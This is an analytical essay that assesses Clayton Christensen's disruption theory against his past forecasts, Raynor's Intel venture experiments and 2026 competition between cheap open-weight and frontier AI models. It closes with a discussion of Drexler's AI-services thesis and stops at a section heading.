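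The fund's 64% loss is weak evidence about the theory. The fund opened at the peak of the technology bubble, and InvestmentNews' *Remember the tech wreck* reports that three other technology funds, all of which survived the slump, fell 51%, 61% and 70%. Raynor adds that nobody in the debate has listed the fund's holdings, so the manager may have bought companies that the theory would not have favored. The loss does show that a disruptive label did not protect investors in the crash. Ethier (2017), in *HBS Star Prof In Court Over Investment*, describes a later fund of Christensen's with a similar name, whose dispute with a former manager went to court, but the lawsuit is not evidence about that fund's investments.

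Two large companies also acted on the theory with Christensen's help or encouragement. In 1998 Intel launched the Celeron, a cheaper and slower processor, to stop its rival AMD from gaining a foothold at the bottom of the market. In the interview *Michael E. Raynor* (Morris), Raynor says a separate unit in Israel developed the chip and that it quickly became Intel's largest processor line by revenue. He also says Andy Grove credited the theory with making Intel see the threat early, though he bases this on a conversation with Christensen.

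Kodak did less well. According to King, Christensen worked with the company on its response to digital photography and praised how Kodak carried it out. Kodak had early success in digital cameras, but this did not save it, partly because cameras earned so little without film. Its rival Fujifilm prospered by using its chemical skills in other products, such as coatings for flat screens. Kodak could use the theory to foresee the threat, but not to judge whether the new market was worth winning.

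### Half of all high school courses

The clearest forecast concerns American schools. In May 2008 Christensen and Michael Horn, who ran an education institute with him, predicted that about half of courses would be online by 2019. Their book with Curtis Johnson, *Disrupting Class*, said the same of high school courses. According to a press release from the Christensen Institute (2008), then called the Innosight Institute, about a million students were taking online courses in 2007, 22 times as many as in 2000 but only about 1% of all enrollments. The share was forecast to reach 10% in about six years.

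They obtained these dates from a substitution curve. This method follows the ratio of new to old instead of the new product's share, and assumes that the ratio grows by a constant percentage every year. In 2007 the ratio was 1 to 99. To reach 1 to 1 by 2019 it had to grow by about 47% a year, somewhat more slowly than online enrollments had grown since 2000. The result depends heavily on that rate:

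| Yearly growth in the ratio | Online share in 2013 | Online share in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 9% | 50% |
| 30% | 5% | 19% |
| 20% | 3% | 8% |

Fast growth from a very small base is common and usually slows. The theory of disruption doesn't specify a growth rate, so Christensen and Horn had to take one from seven years of data, when online courses were still rare.

*Disrupting Class* forecast that half of high school courses would be online by 2019, but the actual share was far lower. Watson (2019), in *Disrupting Class got the numbers wrong but the theory right*, wrote that the disruption had not happened, though he still defended the theory. The Christensen Institute asked whether disruption had occurred and answered "yes and no", noting that nobody had collected the data needed to check the forecast. Without that data the exact percentage is unknown, but a rough count would have been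 enough to tell 10% from 50%.

The wording of the forecast also became looser. The 2008 forecast was that the courses would be "delivered online". Five years later, Education Next's *Data Support Disruption Theory As Online, Blended Learning Grow* described the original forecast as "online in some form or fashion", which could include a class that meets in a school and uses software for part of the lesson. Under the later wording, the forecast might have come true. The pandemic put most lessons online for a while in 2020, but this was after the deadline and had nothing to do with students choosing a cheaper alternative.

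### Half of all colleges

Christensen made two forecasts about American colleges that people often confuse. In *Will half of all colleges really close in the next decade?* (2018), Horn recalls that he and Christensen predicted in the *New York Times* in 2013 that "the bottom 25% of every tier" would disappear or merge in 10 to 15 years. Christensen went further in speeches and interviews. According to Higher Education Today's *Are More Colleges Closing* (2019), he forecast in 2011 that half of colleges would close by 2026. When an interviewer asked in 2017 whether he still expected as many as half to be bankrupt or closed within a decade, he said "Um, yes" and added that it might take nine years, according to ListEdTech's *Christensen Scorecard*. He and Horn later admitted that they had "played with those predictions over time", in a passage quoted by Legal Insurrection.

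The deadline for the forecast of one half is close, and closures are far below that level on any count. The forecast of one quarter has until 2028, and the closure figures vary widely with what they include. The figures most favorable to the forecast come from the Cato Institute's *What to Make of the Wave of College Closures*. Of 4,724 institutions that granted degrees in 2013, 726 had closed by 2022–23, or about 15%. If closures continued at the same average pace for six more years, the total would reach almost exactly 25%. Horn, who also counts mergers, puts the figure above 15% too in *Will 25 percent of colleges consolidate*. By then he had extended his deadline to 20 years, though he thought the forecast might come true without the extra time.

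But most of the colleges that closed were for-profit, and only about 5% were public, according to ListEdTech. Closures of four-year colleges also peaked at 239 in 2016, an unusual year. Higher Education Today found 30 more nonprofit institutions in 2019 than in 2010.

Closures have since been much rarer than forecast. The College Fix's *16 colleges closed in 2025 and more could shut down in 2026* (2026) reports 14 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and at least 16 in 2025. Even if all 58 were public or nonprofit, they would amount to about 2% of the 2,779 such institutions covered in Kelchen's *An Updated Look at the Financial Health of American Higher Education* (2026). The forecast was for a quarter of every tier, so failures concentrated among for-profit colleges would not fulfil it even if the overall total reached 25%.

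Whether the closures support the theory also depends on why they happened. Raynor says in his interview with Morris that a horoscope may often be right but has no true predictive power, because its premises are false. Christensen expected online rivals to take the colleges' students. Kelchen, Ritter and Webber (2025), in *Colleges Are Closing. Who Might Be Next?*, list falling enrollment as the first cause, but enrollment could fall because of competition or because there are fewer young people. Some of the for-profit colleges had also pioneered online degrees, so they were the kind of entrant Christensen expected to disrupt the others.

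### Electric cars and the industry forecasts of 2004

*The Innovator's Dilemma* ends its argument with a chapter on electric cars, in which Christensen imagines himself managing a large carmaker's electric program. He meant it to show how to use the theory and did not claim to know whether electric cars would win. Electric cars of the 1990s had too little range and acceleration for most drivers, so he looked for buyers who would not mind. He suggested parents who would be glad to give a teenager a slow car with a short range, and drivers in crowded Asian cities. He expected the car to be simple, cheap and made with proven technology, and wanted a small independent organization to sell it.

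In the United States the market developed in the opposite direction, with Tesla starting with an expensive sports car and then moving to cheaper models. China provides some support for Christensen. The Hongguang Mini, a tiny electric car launched there in 2020 for short city trips, was very cheap and for a time outsold every other electric model in the country. But its manufacturer was a joint venture partly owned by General Motors, so it was not an outsider to the industry. By 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric, including plug-in hybrids.

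*Seeing What's Next* (2004), by Christensen, Scott Anthony and Erik Roth, applied the theory to whole industries. It mostly describes signs to watch for and seldom commits itself to a date. Three of its themes can still be compared with what happened:

- **Telephones.** They saw mobile and internet calling as threats to the landline business, while recognizing that the established companies might absorb them. Mobile phones did replace most landlines. Raynor noted in 2014 that no major American landline company had gone bankrupt as a result, and AT&T and Verizon, which grew out of the old telephone system, became leaders in mobile service.
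- **Aircraft.** They thought that makers of small regional jets could move up and challenge Boeing and Airbus. Bombardier of Canada tried, with a larger jet called the C Series, but the cost was too much for it. Airbus took control of the program in 2018 and now sells the plane as its own.
- **Computer chips.** They argued that processors were becoming faster than many customers needed, which would favor specialists over companies like Intel that designed and made their own chips. Specialists did overtake Intel, with firms such as Nvidia designing chips and TSMC manufacturing them. But much of their growth came from customers who wanted all the speed they could get, so overshoot is a poor explanation.

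### The forecasts together

| Date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Electric cars will start with simple models for undemanding drivers | None | Mostly wrong in the US, partly right in China |
| 2004 | Mobile and internet calling threaten landlines | None | Right about landlines, but the old companies adapted |
| 2004 | Regional jet makers may challenge Boeing and Airbus | None | Has not happened |
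| 2004 | Specialists will gain on integrated chipmakers | None | Right, but doubtful reason |
| January 2006 | The iPod will lose to modular players | None | Wrong |
| June 2007 | Phones will disrupt the iPod | None | Right |
| June 2007 | Google has a good run ahead | None | Right |
| June 2007 | The iPhone will have limited success | None | Wrong |
| 2008 | Half of high school courses will be online | 2019 | Wrong |
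| 2011, repeated in 2017 | Half of colleges will close or go bankrupt | 2026–2027 | Nowhere near coming true |
| 2012 | Modular phones will defeat Apple's | None | Right about sales volume, wrong about Apple |
| 2013 | The bottom quarter of every tier of colleges will disappear or merge | 2028 | Open, but unlikely |

Clayton Christensen also correctly forecast that disk drive makers would not lead in flash memory, though he already knew how their first attempts at it had ended.

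This table can't give a reliable success rate, because critics have kept writing about the failed forecasts for years, while hardly anyone writes about a correct one, such as the forecast that Google would do well. The 2007 interview is a little more informative because it contains three forecasts made on the same occasion, two of which were right, although people remember the interview because of the one that was wrong.

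Nine of the 12 forecasts also had no deadline. A forecast that modular phones will eventually defeat Apple's, for example, cannot be proved wrong while Apple exists. The other three had dates. Two of those dates have arrived or nearly arrived, and both forecasts were wrong by a wide margin. All three concern education, where governments pay for much of the service and students cannot easily switch, so they may be harder cases for the theory than phones or disk drives.

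Christensen also didn't attach probabilities to any of these predictions. A "limited" chance for the iPhone could mean 5% or 40%. At 5%, he would have had to make about 20 such forecasts before we should expect one of the products to succeed. A success at 40% is unsurprising, but then the theory would have been of little use to Nokia. The forecasts with deadlines give reason to distrust the theory as a guide to timing, but they are too few and too vague to show whether someone who uses it does better than someone who doesn't.

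### Raynor's experiments with Intel's ventures

In *Disruption theory as a predictor of innovation success/failure* (2011), Raynor tried to test the theory's predictions directly, using 48 new businesses that Intel had supported with $250,000 to $2 million each between about 1995 and 2005. He asked business students to predict which had survived and compared their predictions with and without training in the theory. The students had to consider whether the company was an entrant or an incumbent, whether its product was sustaining or disruptive, and whether the business was independent of an established organization. Raynor told Morris that he did not need to look at the managers, the technology or the competition.

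About 10% of the 48 ventures succeeded, according to the publisher's description on the SAU Tech college bookstore's website. Up to 15% of the ventures chosen by trained students survived. Raynor describes this gain both as five percentage points and as an improvement of about 50%. The publisher puts the improvement at "almost 40 percent" and adds that Raynor repeated the experiments with more than 300 students. According to David Hurst's review of Raynor's book in *strategy+business*, the theory again did better than the alternatives in a follow-up study, in which students judged business plans that start-ups had presented to investors.

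A reader who hears that the theory makes predictions 50% more accurate might imagine that accuracy rose from 60% to 90%. It helps to compare the result with a simple rule. If five of the 48 ventures survived, someone who predicted that every one would fail would have been right 43 times, or 90% of the time, without reading a single business plan. Now suppose that students had to pick 20 ventures:

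| Method | Ventures picked | Survivors among them | Right about all 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict that all fail | 0 | None | 43 (90%) |
| Pick at random, typical result | 20 | 2 (10%) | 27 (56%) |
| Pick with a 15% survival rate | 20 | 3 (15%) | 29 (60%) |

Predicting that every venture will fail gives the highest accuracy, but it doesn't help an investor who has to choose some of them. The survival rate of the chosen ventures is a better measure for investors, and raising it from 10% to 15% would be valuable across hundreds of investments. In this example, though, the improvement is only one additional survivor. Someone picking 20 ventures at random would find at least three of the five survivors about a third of the time.

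Raynor reports that the improvement was statistically significant. Testing more students makes it more certain that training changed how people judged these 48 ventures, but it cannot show that the same training would work on other ventures. All the businesses also had the same corporate parent. King suggests that the Intel study might instead support the idea that companies do better with sustaining innovations. If so, students could have improved their choices by favoring ventures close to Intel's existing business, without learning anything about how entrants displace incumbents.

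The experiments are still the best evidence that the theory can help someone predict. Raynor gave the same task to people with and without the theory, a comparison missing from Christensen's own forecasts, though he acknowledges "all kinds of limitations". The publisher overstates the evidence by claiming that this is the only theory statistically proven to predict, a claim repeated on Penguin Random House's page for *The Innovator's Manifesto*. In the book, Raynor also used Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine that sedates patients with less help from anesthesia specialists, to show how a company can deliberately pursue disruption. Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in 2016 because of poor sales.

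Thomas Thurston, who had analyzed Intel's ventures and later founded the forecasting firm Growth Science, has reported much higher accuracy for a related method. He has described his results in interviews and company material, but the firm treats its models as proprietary, and outsiders have no full list of its forecasts to compare with the outcomes. The percentage alone is also not enough to judge the method. Five of Intel's 48 ventures survived, so predicting that all of them would fail would be right about 43. A method that was right about 45 would be 94% accurate, but it could have found two of the five survivors with no false alarms, or all five with three false alarms. An investor would pay far more for the second result.

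## Are cheap AI models disrupting frontier systems?

Christensen died in 2020, before chatbots became an industry, but other writers have applied his theory to that industry. Many did so after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

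Choudhury, Balasubramanian and Xu (2025) argued in *Why DeepSeek shouldn't have been a surprise* that disruption theory could have predicted a challenger like DeepSeek. A former doctoral student of Christensen's, writing for the business school IMD, made a similar argument. Philippe Silberzahn (2025) wrote in *Disruptive innovation* that OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia "are themselves being disrupted, in just a few months". All three explained DeepSeek's R1 model after it appeared, so none counts as a successful forecast.

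*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Nvidia researchers, makes a different claim about AI agents, which are software in which a language model plans steps and uses tools. It argues that most of these steps are narrow and repetitive, so a small model trained for the job can do them more cheaply. The paper defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

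Claims about cheap general models, specialized models and models small enough for a laptop are separate, though people often conflate them. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was a general model with 671 billion parameters, far too large for a laptop. Cheap general models could displace frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, even if specialized models never caught on. Specialized models could also take over routine work while frontier models kept the rest.

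The Diplomat (2025) objected that DeepSeek's advances were incremental, not disruptive, because they made known techniques more efficient. This objection doesn't count against the theory, since a disruptive product can use ordinary technology, as small disk drives did.

### Are open-weight models catching up?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, but well below the 158.2 of GPT-5.5, which came out the same month.

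The gap does not seem to be closing. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025, and a year later found a gap of six to seven months in cyber skills. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photos, the gap was about seven months. Stanford HAI (2026) found that the top closed model's lead in a ranking based on human votes grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. Interconnects AI adds that the standard tests give an incomplete picture of the gap because they use simple setups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to work with.

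But like Pell's countertop dishwasher, a cheap model only has to become good enough. If a company wants a model to sort customer emails, and frontier models first do this well enough in January, an open-weight model with a four-month lag can do it in May. The company then has little reason to keep paying more. A company that wants the best available model for finding software flaws will still be buying from the leaders in May. Whether a four-month lag lets cheap models displace frontier ones therefore depends partly on how much work is like sorting emails.

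Open-weight models can now do a wider range of work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, but the theory predicts this move from simpler to more demanding work.

### Have the leaders ignored the low end?

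Developers charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that open-source models cost 90% less than closed models of the same intelligence. All prices have also been falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year. It measures the cost of the whole test, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many tokens.

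OpenAI competed with newcomers for the cheapest work, which Christensen's incumbents would have left to them. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the prices below, in dollars per million tokens. Cached input is text from earlier in a conversation that the model has already processed. The last column shows what a hypothetical coding job with 970,000 cached tokens, 20,000 new input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost at these prices.

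| Model and date in 2026 | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | 0.8 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, June | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 | 17.7 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July 30 | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | 3.5 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna, September | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | 1.7 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | 88.5 cents |
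| GPT-6.1 Sol, September | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | 23.7 cents |

In June, OpenAI's cheapest new model would have cost about 21 times as much as DeepSeek's for this job, but by late September it cost only twice as much as DeepSeek's. This comparison assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens. DeepSeek has since cut its prices again, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

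Established disk drive makers that moved to a smaller size were about two years behind the entrants. But OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% about three months after DeepSeek launched V4 Flash, and had already been selling another cheap model, GPT-5 nano, since 2025. OpenAI also undercut itself with GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf judged comparable to its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Astra had gone on sale less than a month earlier at five times Sol's price for new input and output. Fear of cannibalizing its own sales evidently did not stop OpenAI, perhaps because it expected rivals to take those customers anyway.

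Anthropic fit Christensen's account better, at least until the summer. In July, its cheapest model cost just over two-thirds of the average price per token on a service run by the software company Vercel, while V4 Flash cost a sixteenth. Customers who wanted the lowest prices had to leave Anthropic, as Vercel points out in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). But Anthropic then made a temporary discount on Claude Sonnet 5 permanent and launched Claude Opus 5.5 at a lower price than its predecessor. By October, 26% of teams were using its mid-range Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 22% were using its smaller Haiku 5.5, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*.

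The prediction that leaders will ignore the low end has therefore failed for OpenAI and looks doubtful for Anthropic. Christensen's reasoning may explain why. Digital Equipment could not sell personal computers at a margin that covered its costs, whereas an AI developer can use the same researchers, data centers and sales channels for expensive and cheap models. For such a firm, cheap models may be a sustaining innovation, though they may still be less profitable than expensive ones. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports that the price war may hurt margins even as it raises demand.

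### Do buyers still pay for the best model?

Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that passes requests from its customers' software to many models, provides data on open-weight models in 2026. The August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), and the September figures come from Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of estimated spending |
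|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | 71% | About 23% |

These unaudited figures come from one company, Vercel, whose customers can switch models by changing one line of code. Vercel calculates spending from list prices. Its July figures count only four open-weight developers, so part of the August jump could come from a change in method.

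The growth in usage is striking, but closed models still received about 77% of the spending in September. Total spending grew by 37% in July, so spending on closed models grew by 25% to 30% that month even as their share fell. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending.

Some buyers seem to have more capability than they need. Businesses facing rising bills found that they did not need the most advanced models for most tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*. Vercel found that the average price per token fell by 13.6% in July entirely because customers chose cheaper models. But a quarter of the teams it followed moved to better models and paid at least 20% more per token than the month before. These teams had typically been paying less than average.

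The investor Tunguz reports that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a similar service, go to models that are not state of the art. The six that handle most of this traffic deliver about 77% of the frontier's performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. The 84% share has stayed roughly constant. If frontier models were overshooting the needs of more and more customers, as these figures might suggest, it should have risen. Buying a cheaper model also doesn't prove overshoot in the strict sense, as Adner's model of buyers showed.

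Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's service fell from 65% in July to about 32% by the November report, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. This seems to be the best evidence that buyers have stopped paying for the leader, but price cuts lower a company's share of spending even if it keeps every customer. If Anthropic had halved its prices in July and usage had stayed the same, its share would have fallen from 65% to 48%. Some of its business also went to another leader, OpenAI, whose share rose from about 9% in December to nearly 15%. On OpenRouter, companies that used both OpenAI and Anthropic tools spent about equally on each in September, whereas three-quarters of that spending had gone to Anthropic at the start of the year.

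Company revenue is a broader measure, though these figures are also unaudited. In August, Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, a yearly rate projected from recent sales, above $65 billion. In October, Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, reported that Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast, but more slowly than before. Losing business to cheap rivals could slow a company's growth, but so could cutting its own prices or becoming very large.

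### Can specialized models beat general ones?

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that small models will take over much of the work inside agents because they are capable enough, easier to adapt and cheaper to run. A model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. The paper proposes that a company record the requests its agent makes, group similar ones, and train a small model for each group on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends using small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases.

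Direct comparisons give mixed results. In *LoRA Land*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained ten small models separately on each of 31 tasks, such as classifying text. The trained models beat GPT-4 by an average of 10 points, although GPT-4 stayed ahead on some broader tasks, such as writing Python code. Most of the researchers worked for Predibase, a company that sold this kind of training.

Nori and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in medicine. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, they reported that GPT-4, with no extra medical training, outperformed Med-PaLM 2, which Google had trained for medical questions. They gave GPT-4 solved examples similar to each question, had it reason step by step, and combined several of its answers. This method used more computing per question than a single answer would, and the researchers worked at Microsoft, a major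 investor in OpenAI.

The Nvidia researchers also say that a model with 7 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, outperforms Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. DeepSeek built it from a mathematics model, and its 2025 report on R1 shows that its advantage depends on the subject:

| Task | Specialized model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| 31 mostly narrow language tasks | Small trained models, 10 points ahead on average | GPT-4 |
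| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | Med-PaLM 2, 86.5% | GPT-4, 90.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 55.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 49.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65.0% |

Training a small model for a specific task can clearly make up for its size, but these results are too old to show whether it still does against the general models of 2026. A buyer would now compare a specialized model with something like GPT-6 Luna, which is newer and far cheaper than GPT-4 was.

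Falling prices for general models could also remove much of the reason to specialize. The Nvidia researchers accept that a specialized model is harder to keep busy and that a company may have to pay people to maintain it. Suppose a general model costs $1 per thousand requests, while a specialized one costs 30 cents plus $2,000 a month for training and upkeep:

| Requests per month | General model | General model after an 80% price cut | Specialized model |
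|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1,000 | $200 | $2,300 |
| 5 million | $5,000 | $1,000 | $3,500 |
| 20 million | $20,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |

Before the price cut, the specialized model is cheaper for a company with more than about 3 million requests a month. Afterwards it is never cheaper, so the company would need another reason to use it, such as speed, accuracy or data privacy.

Companies are nonetheless using specialized models. PYMNTS reports that the payments company Ramp and the accounting firm EY are adapting Nvidia's open models to read financial documents. According to Clubic, models that classify, score or choose between options instead of writing text now receive almost a third of the requests on Vercel's service. These requests are often short, so their share of spending is probably much smaller.

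This looks like a foothold, but it is hard to see how a specialized model would move upmarket. Training a model to read invoices better doesn't make it better at writing software. In Raynor's terms, a specialized model lacks an extendable core, unless the real product is the method of training such models and each new one gets cheaper to make. The Nvidia researchers themselves expect agents to combine small models with large ones. If they are right, specialized models would do some of the work frontier models do now, but would not replace them.

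### How strong is the case for disruption?

Supporters of the disruption claim can point to the rapid rise of open-weight models. Their share of tokens on Vercel's service rose from 7% at the end of 2025 to 71% in September, and their share of spending rose from under 4% to about 23% in three months. The newer ones do work that only closed models could do a year ago. Little ties customers to a supplier, either. Clubic reports that three in four teams using a model leave it within a month of its peak, and six in ten of those that switch choose a different developer.

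However, open-weight models remain months behind the frontier, the leaders have cut prices quickly, and most spending still goes to closed models. Customers can switch easily, so an entrant may struggle to keep those it wins. An open-weight developer may also have to compete with other companies that run its model and sell access to it. The evidence so far supports the claim that cheap models are disrupting the low end of the market, but not that they are displacing the leading developers.

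Patience describes another possibility, in which open-weight models limit what frontier developers can charge without winning much of the market. These developers would then keep their customers but might not earn enough to pay for the next model. Christensen's theory is about who wins the customers, so it is little help in predicting this outcome.

Better evidence should arrive soon. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public as early as November 2026 and OpenAI in 2027, according to Hindustan Times, and public companies have to publish audited accounts. By the end of 2028, the following observations would do most to settle the two claims:

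| What to measure | Evidence for disruption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all business spending on AI models | Open-weight models take more than half for a full year | They stay below a quarter |
| The leaders' audited revenue | It falls while total spending on AI rises | It grows as fast as total spending |
| The extra price buyers pay for the best closed model | It shrinks even though the model's lead does not | It lasts as long as the lead does |
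| Customers who leave a frontier model for a cheaper one | Most choose an entrant and stay with it | Most choose a leader's cheaper model or later move back up |
| Specialized models against current cheap general ones | They win on total cost, including upkeep, across many kinds of work | They win only on a few high-volume tasks |

The fourth row matters most for the theory's explanation of why incumbents lose. If customers switch from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheap model has replaced a frontier one, but the incumbent, OpenAI, still supplies them.

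## What does the theory imply for unified AI agents and AI services?

DeepSeek's R1 and the OpenAI models it competed with are all general models, so the rise of cheap models does not show whether advanced AI will consist of unified agents or many separate services. AI researchers have debated this since at least 2019, mostly without using Christensen's theory.

### The case for services

The engineer Eric Drexler made the main case for services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that people value AI systems for the tasks they do, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. No single task requires every skill, so customers gain little from one agent that has them all. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service in Drexler's sense as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. When customers want something new, other services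 develop it.

He argues in part that organic chemistry and financial management have so little in common that two systems can learn them separately, and combining them would bring little benefit. He also argues that a company using separate systems can test each one, reuse it elsewhere and have rival systems check its work.

Drexler counts an agent with a limited job as a service. He thinks someone will probably build a general, self-directed agent unless others prevent it, but he expects services to reach superhuman ability first. Those services would then meet most of the demand for such an agent and could help people control it.

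### The case for unified agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that waiting for people limits how much faster software can speed up decisions, as in high-speed trading. Suppose a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes and software for the other half. Making the software ten times as fast makes the whole decision only 1.8 times as fast, and no improvement to the software could more than double the speed. A firm that lets the software act alone escapes this limit. Gwern adds that systems able to choose their own actions learn better, because they can pick which data to collect and study.

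This is a good reason to expect firms to remove people from routine decisions, but a weaker reason to expect unified agents, because a chain of bounded services could also trade without waiting for a person. Gwern was arguing against "tool AI", which only gives people information, whereas Drexler's services can act.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, responded to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Thinking Complete, 2019), arguing that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the text. He also argues that many tasks draw on the same abilities, so building those abilities into one system would be more efficient than repeating them in every service. If that system could learn new tasks as quickly as people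 do, it would also avoid retraining.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson sides with Drexler. Firms tend to make something themselves when it needs close coordination with the rest of the business or when a contract for it would be hard to write, but otherwise buying it is usually more efficient. Hanson points out that people have often overestimated how large firms would become and how easily programmers could build big software systems without much internal structure. He suspects that Drexler's critics are repeating the mistake. His comparison implies that forecasters should measure how closely the parts of a job have to coordinate, but he doesn't measure this for AI.

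### Christensen's argument, reconstructed

None of these writers bases the argument on Christensen. Those who do apply his theory to AI have mostly asked other questions. In *Why AI is different and what disruptive innovation theory predicts*, Ojomo (2025) expects AI tools to move from narrow tasks into companies' core work. The post *Incumbents might be replaced during AI takeoff* is about whether established food companies or AI start-ups will win.

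Ben Thompson comes closest in Stratechery's *AI Integration and Modularization*, from 2024. He uses the companion claim from *The Innovator's Solution* to compare Google, which makes everything from its own chips to its own apps, with Amazon, which lets customers choose among other firms' models. But he is comparing how companies supply AI, and either company could sell agents or services. The following argument is therefore a reconstruction and not a forecast that Christensen made:

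1. AI performance falls short of what buyers need, so integrated systems lead.
2. Performance will come to exceed what buyers need on the tasks they care about.
3. Buyers can specify the interfaces between AI components in advance.
4. Services will therefore take over from unified agents.

Whether performance falls short depends on the job. Cheap models already sort emails well enough for many companies, so AI services should be gaining ground on such work now. On long jobs, performance can look more than good enough at each step and still fall well short overall, because small errors add up. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will finish a 20-step job correctly 82% of the time. At 95% a step, the figure is 36%.

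Christensen and Raynor expect integrated products to lead because fixed interfaces limit engineers' choices. Rohin Shah, another of Drexler's critics, made much the same point about AI. In the comments that Hanson quotes, Shah says that a system trained on a whole task usually beats one that people have divided into parts.

Yet AI fell much further short of what users needed in 2019, when most AI products were narrow systems such as translators and image classifiers. Ngo and Shah both expected services to come first and unified agents later, the reverse of Christensen's order. Shah's reason was that structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. Christensen's defenders could reply that a translator was an integrated product built for a narrow task. Even so, unified agents cannot come first until someone knows how to build one, however far existing products fall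 short.

**Will performance overshoot?** Christensen and Raynor thought that improvement "almost always outstrips" what customers can use, according to a passage in MIT Sloan Management Review. But experts found this overshoot in only 17 of their 77 cases. Some needs for AI have a ceiling, so a company that processes invoices gains nothing from a system more capable than that task requires. Other needs grow as rivals or attackers improve, as they do for a bank whose attackers also use AI.

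Thompson's argument that a phone can never be too pleasant to use could also apply to AI agents. An agent that needs fewer instructions is easier to use, so consumers might keep paying for it even when separate services could do the same work.

**Can buyers specify the interfaces?** Buyers can easily replace one disk drive with another because the connection is standard and the drive's performance is easy to measure. AI has some standard connections too, such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and its rivals later adopted. It specifies how a model exchanges messages with outside tools, but not what counts as a sound legal analysis in those messages.

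Ngo argues that interfaces people can understand will perform worse than ones a system learns. Language models weaken this objection somewhat, because two components can now exchange instructions and clarifications in ordinary language, so a job can be divided between them without fixing every detail in advance. But this flexibility also makes it harder for buyers to verify the result, and modularity requires that they be able to.

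### Why the forecast depends on timing

Even if every premise is true, the theory favors unified agents before overshoot and services after it. Each job also reaches that point at a different time. Suppose performance either doubles every year or grows by 50%:

| Job | Performance needed, compared with today's | Overshoot if performance doubles yearly | Overshoot if it grows by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
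| Sorting invoices | Half | Already | Already |
| Checking contracts | 4 times | After 2 years | After 3.4 years |
| Running a research program | 64 times | After 6 years | After 10.3 years |
| Defending a network against AI that improves equally fast | Always twice what is available | Never | Never |

After three years of doubling, the theory would favor services for invoices and contracts, and unified agents for research and defense. People who had forecast a win for services and people who had forecast the opposite could both claim to be right, so a useful forecast has to specify the job and the date.

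The order matters even more for Drexler, because his hopes for safety depend on capable services existing before general agents do. If Christensen's theory applies, unified agents come before services in the hardest jobs. The theory then supports Drexler's view of where AI ends up, but his critics' view of the years before that, when people would most need help from safe services.

### How developers build AI systems now

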